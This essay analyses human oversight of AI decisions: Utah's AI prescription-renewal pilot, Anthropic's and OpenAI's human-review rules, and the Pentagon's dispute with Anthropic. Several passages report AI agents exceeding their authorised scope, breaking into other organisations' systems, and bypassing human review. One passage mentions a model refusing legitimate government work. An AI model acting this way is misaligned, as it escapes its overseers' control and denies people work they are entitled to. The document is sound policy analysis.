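|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | In the loop |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it reaches the pharmacy | Out of the loop, with a later check |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Out of the loop |

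In phase two, a doctor who spots a mistake may still reach the patient before she has taken much of the drug. In phase three, a 5% sample would catch only about one in 20 wrong renewals, so it can help the state estimate the error rate but does little for the individual patient. Pharmacists are a partial safeguard in every phase, because Doctronic must mark each renewal as coming from an AI and pharmacists can refer any renewal to a Doctronic doctor.

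### The evidence for Doctronic

Doctronic supported its application to renew prescriptions with a study of 500 urgent-care video visits. Its AI recommended the same treatment plan as the doctor in 99.2% of them, though its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. A bigger problem is that the study did not test prescription renewals, which differ from urgent care. A patient with a sore throat describes a new illness, but a patient who has taken a blood pressure drug for six years may feel well while her kidneys get worse.

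Phase one is a reasonable way to test the AI, since it works on real requests while doctors approve each renewal. In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to doctors, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious.

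Out of 1,000 requests, then, the AI would recommend 720 renewals, and a doctor would want to know more in about 65 of those cases. Without prior review, all 65 would go straight to the pharmacy. The State of Utah told its medical board that the disagreements generally involved mild risks, and that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on an economics blog, cites state data showing that at least one of two doctors agreed with 97% of the recommendations. At that rate, both doctors would disagree with about 22 of the 720.

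These figures are encouraging, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes. The state has since begun an independent review. Doctronic's doctors also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, a reviewer might agree with a recommendation she would have rejected after talking to the patient. In the IDx-DR trial, by contrast, the experts worked from their own, better images.

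The agreement also requires Doctronic to report how often doctors agree with the AI but sets no minimum rate. The state said in April that the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two. Without a minimum, officials can wait until they see the results to decide what counts as consistent.

The numbers of patients are low for detecting rare but serious errors. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/250, or 1.2%. If they found none among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, it could still be as high as about 0.24%, or 240 in 100,000. With 192 drugs, the first 250 patients average little more than one per drug. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in every class of drugs, which would be a much better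 test, but the signed agreement sets only a number of patients, not a number for each class.

Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review. The pilot can't support that claim, because it measures how often the AI agrees with doctors and does not compare the health of the AI's patients with that of doctors' patients. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. It also said that the state had no robust evidence of benefits yet and that outside testers had found weaknesses someone might exploit deliberately.

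### What the critics say

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after the launch. Its members argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or notice a side effect. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) stated that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so patients were receiving the normal standard of care.

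That answered the request to stop phase one, but many of the critics are more worried about what comes after it. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, wrote that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, and that agreement rates alone don't show that a tool is safe to use independently. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes for a renewal may, for example, mention a headache or a rash, and someone has to work out whether the drug is causing it.

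How much is lost without a doctor depends on what doctors do now. Doctronic says doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, an AI that asks eight sets of questions may detect more than a busy doctor who clicks "approve". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) made a similar comparison when considering whether the AI should have to see a patient's health record. It weighed the benefits of access against the limited information American clinicians routinely use to renew prescriptions. The state later tightened its requirements on records and continuity of care.

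Comparing the AI with doctors is fair, but nobody in the pilot has measured how often Utah's doctors wrongly renew the same drugs in their ordinary work. The state therefore can't yet tell whether the AI is better.

### Who pays if a renewal harms someone

Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor. Under its agreement with the state, injured patients keep any legal remedies they already have against the company. Doctronic also promises to cover any losses the pilot causes the two state agencies that waived the rules. Most of the risk therefore stays with the company that built the AI.

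Each renewal still carries a doctor's name. The licensing division has agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being named on renewals that the AI made, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient. Once prior review ends, the named doctor may know nothing about the case. As with some of Michigan's fraud findings, people may assume from the name that there was more scrutiny than there was, but here the state has accepted this in advance.

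Michelle Mello of Stanford, writing in *JAMA Health Forum*, called the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injured patients, TechTarget reports. Preserving a patient's existing legal remedies doesn't give her new ones, so she would still have to persuade a court that the law makes a software company answerable for a medical decision, and establish what standard of care the AI had to meet. Insurance only ensures that there is money to pay her if she wins. The state has since told the medical board that the terms have been updated to clarify liability.

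Federal law is another uncertainty. It technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), and Utah's agreement waives only state rules. However, the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. IDx-DR reached patients after a federal regulator had examined its trial, whereas Doctronic's AI did so under a state waiver.

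### The pilot in late 2026

When Utah published its five-month results, Doctronic's AI had not renewed prescriptions without doctors, although early news reports had described it as doing so. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare there were still "doctors in the loop", although the AI was doing all the work. By November 2026 Utah had kept the program and removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Doctronic's AI therefore counts as partly tested with a doctor approving each renewal and untested without one.

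On October 5 the state announced three more pilots, along with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). August AI will renew prescriptions for stable adults, and Expect Fitness will plan physical therapy for pelvic floor problems. Both need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) adds that August AI's system also screens patients for suicidal thoughts.

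The third company, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its AI chooses a new treatment. The AI scores a patient's acne from a face scan and prescribes one of eight creams or gels. Doctors review the prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, those for the next 400 afterwards, and then at least 10% each month. Nolla met the medical board before the state approved the pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

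Even with no serious errors in 500 patients, the true rate of such errors could be 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. To justify renewing a blood thinner without a doctor by the same reasoning, Doctronic would need far more cases and a separate count for its most dangerous drugs.

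## What AI companies forbid customers to automate and what they hold back

Utah plans to withdraw doctors from prescription renewals in stages. In the second stage, doctors would review renewals only after the pharmacy receives them. If Doctronic's system ran on Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, this would break Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which requires a qualified person to review a medical recommendation before anyone acts on it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also restricts what its customers can automate. Customers must accept these usage policies to use the models, and the Utah example shows that the policies can be stricter than local authorities' requirements.

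### OpenAI's change from "decisions" to "actions"

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective October 29, 2025, prohibited the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, 2026, replaces "decisions" with "actions", which it defines to include decisions, transactions, submissions and any other step with a material effect on someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or similar interests. Its examples are medicine, law, insurance, credit and other financial activities, jobs, housing, education, migration, essential government services, critical infrastructure, the safety components of products, national security, intelligence and law enforcement.

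The areas have barely changed. The 2025 list had thirteen entries because it separated national security from law enforcement, and it did not mention intelligence.

The new wording matters most for AI agents. Suppose a tenant asks an agent to sort out a dispute with her landlord, and the agent submits an online form that gives notice to end her lease. Under the 2025 wording, the client that built the agent could argue that it had decided nothing, since the tenant chose the goal and the landlord would process the form. The 2026 wording covers submissions, and the tenant could lose her home because of this one, so a person has to review it.

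In July 2025, OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* told users not to automate "actions like stock trading or other investment transactions", with no exception for trades that a person had reviewed. The 2026 policy covers every OpenAI product and many more kinds of action, but allows them with human review.

The policy doesn't specify who must do that review, what they need to know, or whether they must finish before the action takes effect. The natural reading is that review comes first, but a client could argue that checking yesterday's payments each morning is enough. In a statement that Amnesty International published in June 2026, OpenAI (2026) said its policies had long prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive domains without "appropriate" human review. Neither version of the rule includes the word "appropriate", which would have given clients at least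 some standard to meet.

A separate rule covers professional advice. Anyone who builds or offers an AI tool that gives other people tailored advice requiring a licence must appropriately involve a licensed professional and must not imply that the AI has professional credentials. The 2025 version prohibited the "provision" of such advice without a professional, and readers could have taken that to cover someone who asked ChatGPT about her own rash. The new version clearly targets businesses that offer tools to others.

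OpenAI can also make exceptions for specific partners. It considers the partner's identity, intended use, safeguards and commitments to comply, and an exception applies only to the approved partner and use, under the approved conditions. The policy allows exceptions to "certain restrictions" but doesn't list them, so an insurer can't tell from the text whether OpenAI would ever exempt it from human review. For national security and law enforcement, the policy requires human judgement and accountability over high-stakes decisions, even for approved customers.

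### Who counts as qualified at Anthropic

The effective date of Anthropic's current policy is November 12, 2026. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, recorded the date from the policy itself, and Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* quotes it from Anthropic's announcement.

Anthropic's policy is more specific than OpenAI's about the reviewer. She must have the training or experience to evaluate the output in the field concerned, and a licence if the law requires one for the underlying activity. She must review the recommendation meaningfully, with authority to change it, before the client gives it to someone as advice or uses it to carry out a decision, and she remains responsible for its accuracy. Besides knowledge and authority, a reviewer needs time, but the policy sets no minimum for each case and no limit on how many cases one person can review.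 A doctor who approved refusals at one a second, as the lawsuit against Cigna alleges, would presumably not be reviewing them "meaningfully", but Anthropic doesn't say what counts as meaningful.

The requirement applies in eleven areas:

| Area | Examples of what needs review |
|---|---|
| Legal | Advising someone on their rights, or preparing documents for them to sign or file |
| Medical | Diagnosing a condition, or recommending or changing a treatment |
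| Finance | Recommending specific investments to a person, or preparing their tax return |
| Credit | Approving or denying a loan, or setting its rate or limit |
| Insurance | Pricing a policy, deciding a claim or cancelling cover |
| Housing | Ranking rental applications, or starting an eviction |
| Employment | Screening applicants, setting shifts or pay, or evaluating a worker |
| Education and credentials | Admitting students, grading decisive exams or revoking a professional licence |
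| Healthcare access | Setting priority on a waiting list, or ending a care program |
| Public benefits and services | Deciding eligibility for a benefit, or its amount |
| Legal status and adjudication | Recommending the outcome of a civil case or an asylum claim |

Criminal justice is missing because Anthropic prohibits customers from using Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest, charge or sentence, even if a person reviews them. OpenAI permits law enforcement uses that it has reviewed and approved.

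Anthropic also requires customers to tell people clearly when advice they receive, or a decision about them, is based on a high-risk recommendation from AI. The notice doesn't have to name Claude or Anthropic. Such a notice would have helped Michigan's claimants, many of whom had no idea how the agency had concluded that they were dishonest.

Neither company's rule depends on how often the system is wrong. A Claude-based program that passed a trial as rigorous as IDx-DR's would still need a qualified person to review each diagnosis, because Anthropic's policy has no exception for tested systems. OpenAI could in principle grant exceptions case by case. The strictness is easy to defend for a general-purpose model, because the supplier sells it to thousands of clients for different jobs and can't know the error rate in each. As far as the supplier can tell, most of those uses are untested. The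 strictness disadvantages the few clients who have measured their system properly and found it better than their staff.

### What Anthropic's exclusions let through

The requirements don't apply to work that is related to a high-risk recommendation but doesn't provide one. Clients don't need a qualified reviewer when they use Claude to explain how a law or treatment works in general, give wellness information, or help someone understand an existing diagnosis. These exclusions are sensible because a website would otherwise need a doctor to approve every article about sleep.

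Two others are harder to apply. One covers "internal drafting, research, summarization, or analysis" that isn't the ultimate recommendation. An insurer that used Claude to do what nH Predict does could say that the estimate of how long a patient would stay was internal analysis and that a doctor made the coverage decision. The insurer might be right under the policy, and then nobody would have to check the estimate that prompted the doctor's review.

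The other exclusion covers cases in which the model only carries out a person's earlier decision, or applies a fixed rule or formula without judging the individual. This makes sense for a program that adds sales tax, but it rests on the assumption that the danger comes from judgement, and much of the harm in Michigan came from MiDAS applying fixed rules without any. If Michigan's agency had told an AI model to divide each quarter's wages by 13 and compare the result with the benefits paid, the model would have exercised no judgement, and the exclusion, read literally, would have covered it. Finding that the claimant had lied would probably fall outside the exclusion, because intent calls for judgement, but the agency had turned intent into a rule as well. Anthropic might well object to such a use on other grounds.

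### Machines that act physically

For equipment that Claude controls, Anthropic accepts a human on the loop. The rules apply when hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval and could move through space shared with people, apply force that could injure someone, control hazardous energy or materials, act on the human body, control safety systems such as fire alarms, or run an industrial process in which a fault could hurt someone.

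In these cases a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. The equipment itself, or a controller that doesn't depend on the model, must enforce limits on things like speed, force, temperature and dose.

A robot that carries boxes through a warehouse would be useless if a person had to approve each movement. Instead, a separate controller can limit its speed to 5 km/h, even if the model sets it to 20 and the supervisor isn't watching. Such a limit isn't subject to automation bias, but it works only for dangers that can be expressed as a number. It wouldn't stop the robot from carrying the wrong chemical at a safe speed.

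An insulin pump controlled by Claude seems to fall under two sets of controls. The policy lists changing a patient's dose as a medical recommendation, which a qualified person must review first, and adjusting a drug as a physical action, which requires only someone able to intervene. On the cautious reading, both sets apply, so the pump would have to wait for approval before every adjustment. The policy's rules don't replace the law on medical devices, so a manufacturer would also have to satisfy a regulator.

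Household devices are exempt if they work within the manufacturer's limits and could cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience. Plans and code are also exempt if a qualified person reviews them before the equipment runs them.

### How Anthropic's rule changed

Anthropic introduced its high-risk requirements in 2024. Its *Updating our Usage Policy* explained that some decisions, such as those involving healthcare or legal guidance, have significant consequences for individuals and require specialised expertise. The summary in its *Usage Policy* (2024) applied the requirements to uses that "pose an elevated risk of harm", regardless of who saw the output.

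In August 2025, as businesses were using Claude more, Anthropic narrowed these requirements. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) said that from September 15 they would apply only to consumer-facing outputs, not to interactions between businesses. This left a large gap. Suppose an employer used Claude to rank 300 job applicants and only a manager saw the ranking. The employer could argue that the output wasn't consumer-facing, so it needed neither a qualified reviewer nor a notice to the applicants, even though the ranking decided who got an interview.

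The 2026 policy removes the limit. Its requirements apply to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation, and they explicitly cover screening and ranking candidates. The test is now whether the output affects an individual. This is a much better test because people are often most exposed to decisions they can't see.

Anthropic described both changes as clarifications, although one required less of business customers and the other required more. *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), by the law firm Marks & Clerk, dates the announcement to October 8, so a client that had designed its hiring process around the 2025 version had about five weeks to find qualified reviewers. Most press coverage was about a different addition, a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards the model.

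### Paying a claim without review

The 2026 policy makes an exception for some recommendations that are "wholly favorable to the individual." Where the law permits, a client can act without human review on such a recommendation to pay an insurance claim, approve coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, grant eligibility for a healthcare service or program, or grant or continue a public benefit or service.

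Suppose Laura's insurer ran its claims system on Claude, and she claimed A$250 for spoiled food. The system could pay her the full amount without human review. If the insurer were to pay her A$240 because some of the food had been close to its expiry date, a qualified person would have to review the decision first, since Anthropic doesn't count a reduced amount, a partial approval or an approval with conditions as wholly favourable. A qualified person would also have to review a refusal. Even if it paid in full, the insurer would have to tell Laura that AI was involved, because the exception for wholly favourable decisions removes only the review.

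Anthropic doesn't explain its reasoning, but the logic resembles Lemonade's, in that the business that saves money on reviewers also pays for the errors they would have caught.

The four permitted decisions also seem to have in common that a favourable decision generally harms no one. Loans are missing from the list, perhaps because a borrower who gets a loan she can't afford is worse off. Jobs and tenancies are missing too, and accepting one applicant for those usually means rejecting the others. Healthcare services are on the list but fit this pattern less well, since a program may have a limited number of places.

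The exception gives insurers a reason to be generous with small claims. Suppose a review costs A$12 in staff time. Reducing Laura's payment would save only A$10, so the insurer does better by paying her in full. If the system values a A$5,000 claim at A$4,500, the review is worthwhile because the reduction would save A$500. Over 100,000 claims like Laura's, the insurer would pay out A$1 million more than it owed but save A$1.2 million on reviews. Customers with small claims would benefit, and so would everyone else if the insurer used the saving to lower premiums.

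Automatic payment costs more if people learn to exploit it. Someone who discovers that the system pays all food claims under A$300 can invent one after every storm and tell their friends. Honest customers would then pay higher premiums, though the file wouldn't list them as people affected by the decision. The insurer has a strong interest in stopping this and will probably set limits and check samples, so Anthropic can reasonably leave the matter to the insurer.

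Public benefits are more worrying, because a wrong payment can later hurt the person who received it. In Michigan and in Robodebt, the government pursued people for money it thought it had overpaid, and Michigan's agency maintained that many of them had received too much. If an AI model continues someone's benefit for 40 weeks when she stopped qualifying after ten, each weekly decision is wholly favourable when it is made. Then the agency discovers the mistake and asks her to repay 30 weeks of benefits that she has already spent on rent. Anthropic's policy would require a person to review a decision to stop the benefit, but not the 30 payments that created the debt. An agency could fix this by promising not to reclaim money from people who had answered its questions honestly. The agency would then bear the cost of the error, as the reasoning behind the exception assumes.

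OpenAI has no equivalent exception. Its rule covers insurance transactions whether or not they favour the claimant, so a client that paid claims automatically would have to argue that the payments weren't high-stakes. That is easy to argue for A$250 of spoiled food but not for A$200,000 after a house fire, even if the system approved the claim in full.

Google's wording comes closer to Anthropic's. Its December 2024 prohibited use policy for generative AI covered automated decisions that have a "material detrimental impact" on individual rights and are made without human supervision in high-risk domains such as employment, healthcare, housing and insurance. A decision to pay an insurance claim in full has no such impact. "Supervision" is also a looser word than "review", and a person watching a screen of pending decisions might satisfy it. Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services calls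 for "appropriate human oversight" where an application may have a consequential impact on, for example, a person's legal position, finances or job opportunities, but leaves the customer to decide what is appropriate.

### What a supplier can see

Both companies say they monitor how customers use their models. Anthropic can warn customers it suspects of a violation, or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and lets customers appeal.

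Suppliers can enforce their rules most easily when the violation is visible in the text. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes how the company deals with violence. Some flagged cases get a detailed human review, and the company aims to revoke access immediately once it finds an offence that warrants a ban. A request for help in planning an attack is easy to recognise, but a request to assess an insurance claim looks the same whether a doctor will spend 20 minutes on the answer or the insurer's software will send it straight to the patient. The supplier can see the file and the recommendation, but not any review, which takes place in the client's own system.

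A supplier could sometimes infer that nobody was checking an agent's recommendations. If the agent recommends a refusal and sends the letter two seconds later, no person can have read the file. But if the client copies the recommendation into another program, the supplier cannot see when the letter is sent. Neither policy requires ordinary clients to keep records of their reviews or report how often reviewers change the output, although a supplier would learn more from such figures than from reading any number of prompts. For example, it could question a client whose reviewer had agreed with 10,000 recommendations in a row.

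OpenAI used to require developers to submit their applications for review and, until October 2022, to wait for approval, according to the changelog in its policy. In November 2022 the company stopped requiring them to register applications and said it would rely on automated and manual monitoring instead. ChatGPT came out later that month, and the old procedure probably would not have survived the number of customers that followed. OpenAI still requires advance approval for a few uses, but insurers, employers and landlords do not need it. The 2025 policy required approval for national security and intelligence purposes, and the 2026 version adds law enforcement and businesses that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models.

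The people affected could help with enforcement, since a patient or job applicant may notice that a decision arrived suspiciously fast. Anthropic's disclosure rule requires clients to tell them that AI was involved, but not whose AI it was. An applicant who suspects that nobody read her application therefore doesn't know which company's rules the employer may have broken, or where to report it.

Marks & Clerk ask whether Anthropic's safety teams can enforce the terms, whether relying partly on Claude to do so is enough, and whether the task belongs to governments instead. Baker Donelson, another law firm, was blunter about OpenAI's 2025 revision. Its *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* pointed out that the tools would answer legal and medical questions exactly as before, and that the changes "essentially attempt to limit liability" for the output.

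Rules that require a human reviewer are probably meant partly to protect the supplier, but they can still do some good. A hospital's lawyers will read the policy before the hospital signs, and many clients will add a reviewer because the contract requires one, even if no one checks. The rules do much less about clients that want to skip the review or whose reviewers approve everything. The supplier is unlikely to find out about either unless a patient sues or a journalist obtains internal documents.

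### What OpenAI held back

Usage policies restrict customers and cost the supplier little beyond lost business. In 2026 OpenAI also restricted itself, which was more expensive. It paused internal use of a model that works as an agent over long periods, and it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported the shelving in September, citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

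An agent's scope is what its user has allowed it to do. Suppose an insurer asks an agent to collect the documents for a claim, and the agent finds that the customer's address is out of date, so it logs in to the policy system and changes it. The change may be correct, but the handler who reviews the claim has no reason to check whether the agent altered anything else. A rule that a person must review high-stakes actions works only if the agent submits those actions for review. An agent that exceeds its scope can therefore bypass human review even though nobody decided to remove it.

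The shelving was therefore a more relevant precaution than another sentence in a usage policy would have been. Customers can't correct such a fault by reviewing more carefully, and OpenAI was much better placed to find it.

The pause on internal use matters because companies use new models internally before they sell them, and customer usage policies don't cover that use. The agent that reached Australia's Medicare statistics in June ran on an unreleased model, so holding back a public launch would not have prevented the breach.

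OpenAI deserves credit for both decisions, with some reservations. It made them in a year when its agents had already broken into other organisations' systems, so it would have found it hard to do nothing. It can also reverse them on its own. If OpenAI concludes next spring that the model now stays within its scope often enough, clients and regulators can't appeal, and its usage policy sets no figure for "often enough".

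### Agents with less supervision

Rules for decisions about individuals have become stricter, but people have been giving agents more freedom in other work, especially programming. Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that its models powered many of the world's leading coding agents. In February 2026 the company reported that new users of its own agent, Claude Code, let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so in over 40%, but they also interrupted it more often. They had moved from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, which may be a sensible response to approval fatigue when the worst likely outcome is a broken program that they can restore from a copy.

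The usage policies allow this. Programming isn't one of the areas on either company's list, and Anthropic's general rule for agents makes users responsible for ensuring that whatever an agent does through its tools and connected systems complies with the policy, but doesn't require anyone to approve the agent's steps.

It is therefore fair to call these companies cautious in what they ask of a client that decides who gets a loan or an operation. Anthropic asks for more than it did a year earlier, and OpenAI has given up a product launch. Their requirements are less cautious when the AI's work is a step removed from decisions about individuals. A welfare agency could have a coding agent write the formula for calculating benefits, which is programming rather than a decision about a specific person. It could then have another model apply the formula to 100,000 claimants, which could also fall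 under Anthropic's exclusions because the model would be following a fixed rule. No qualified person would have to check the formula or the results, even if the formula wrongly treated a quarter's wages as 13 equal weekly amounts.

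## The Pentagon contract dispute over fully autonomous weapons

Anthropic lets ordinary customers use Claude for most high-stakes decisions if a qualified person reviews the output. But it refused to supply the US military with Claude on any terms for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human in the loop. In March 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. One federal court has since struck down the designation under one law, and another court has upheld the designation under the other.

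### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its commercial one and allowed more uses, including offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited the two uses that later caused the dispute.

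In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Meanwhile Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was exchanging draft terms with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

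Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the second threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a supply-chain risk.

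Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. Formal notices followed on March 4, one under Section 3252 of the laws governing the armed forces and one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That same morning Michael had emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

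### Reliability and civil liberties

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defended the two restrictions with different arguments. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them, and using them this way would endanger both American troops and civilians. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. He called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and said that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted.

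The statement gives no error rates. An invented example shows how low they would have to be. Suppose a drone's software classifies 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military, and is right about 99% of each kind:

military vehicles identified as military: 100 × 0.99 = 99

civilian vehicles identified as military: 9,900 × 0.01 = 99

If the drone attacked everything that its software identified as military, half of its targets would be civilian. A person who checked each target first might prevent many of the attacks on civilians, given enough time and a clear picture. The true error rate is also hard to measure, because an enemy will disguise its vehicles and change its habits. Good results on a test range may therefore not hold in the next war.

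Amodei's argument about surveillance concerns civil liberties. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. He wrote that AI could automatically assemble these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, on a massive scale. He added that this was legal only because the law had not caught up.

Better technology could remove Amodei's main objection to fully autonomous weapons, but it would make surveillance more intrusive. The two arguments overlap slightly. Anthropic also raised a reliability problem with surveillance, warning the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei also doubted that an unsupervised weapon could exercise the critical judgement of trained soldiers, which requires more than recognising vehicles.

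Anthropic is in a stronger position to argue about reliability than about surveillance, because it knows a good deal about how its own models fail but has no comparable expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should allow. It can still refuse to take part in surveillance on moral grounds, as any company can, but the Pentagon has more reason to say that Congress should decide that question.

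The weapons restriction also does not cover systems that suggest targets for a human to approve. Manson and Eastland reported in *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it's deemed firm a supply-chain risk* that Claude was one of the models on Maven Smart System, Palantir's military software, and had become central to American operations against Iran. If an officer spent three seconds approving a target that such a system had suggested, a human would be in the loop and Anthropic's restriction would not apply. Civilians' protection would then depend on the officer's review, which would have the same weaknesses as human review of insurance claims.

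### What US policy says about human judgement

The Pentagon's policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such weapons must allow commanders and operators to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

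This does not mean that a person has to approve each attack. A commander might exercise judgement by sending a drone to destroy radar stations within a certain area for one hour. The drone would then choose by itself which objects to attack. What counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

The directive puts more weight on checks before anyone uses the weapon. Developers must test it under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Exceptions include some systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

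The policy therefore permits the kind of weapon Anthropic refused to supply. It is also an internal directive, which the department can rewrite without asking Congress. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", it would have relied on the department's judgement of when a weapon was ready.

The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two sides were arguing less about any planned weapon than about whether a supplier could prohibit the use of its product in one.

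### The Pentagon's reply

The Pentagon's practical concern is that a supplier's restrictions could make a lawful operation fail. Suppose 40 drones are approaching a warship, and the crew's software won't assign targets to the ship's guns because it classifies the request as autonomous warfare. The crew might not have time to switch to another system. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception, but a call would take too long to help the warship.

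The Pentagon also argues that commanders are accountable for the use of force. They answer to their superiors and ultimately to an elected president, and can face prosecution if they break the laws of war. A software supplier has no such duty to the public and can't see the whole operation. A senior defence official told Manson and Eastland that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses.

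Amodei (2026) agreed in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that operational decisions belong to the military, and wrote that his exceptions covered only broad areas of use. A company can likewise refuse to make landmines without commanding anyone's troops. The comparison is imperfect, because an army knows exactly what it lacks when a company won't sell it landmines. Claude does many jobs, and a soldier may not know in advance which requests the exceptions rule out.

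It is unclear how likely such a failure was. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the restrictions in the military contract were only contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model after delivery, and the Pentagon tested each new model before using it. The main example of Claude refusing government work came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

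The fear about future models is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic trains them and could train the next one to refuse more. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the government's lawyer told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Judge Gregory Katsas described the Pentagon's remaining concern as being that "the model is unpredictable."

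That concern also supports Anthropic's position. If the Pentagon can't predict when Claude will refuse a lawful order, it will struggle to predict when Claude will mistake a bus for a troop carrier. This unpredictability is a reason for the military to avoid depending on the model, and a stronger reason to require a person's approval before it fires.

### Two rulings under two laws

On August 27, Lin struck down the designation under Section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public, and had denied it due process by acting before it could respond. She blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Anthropic lost on only a few points, including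 its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, had declined in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. On September 25 the court upheld that designation two to one. Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

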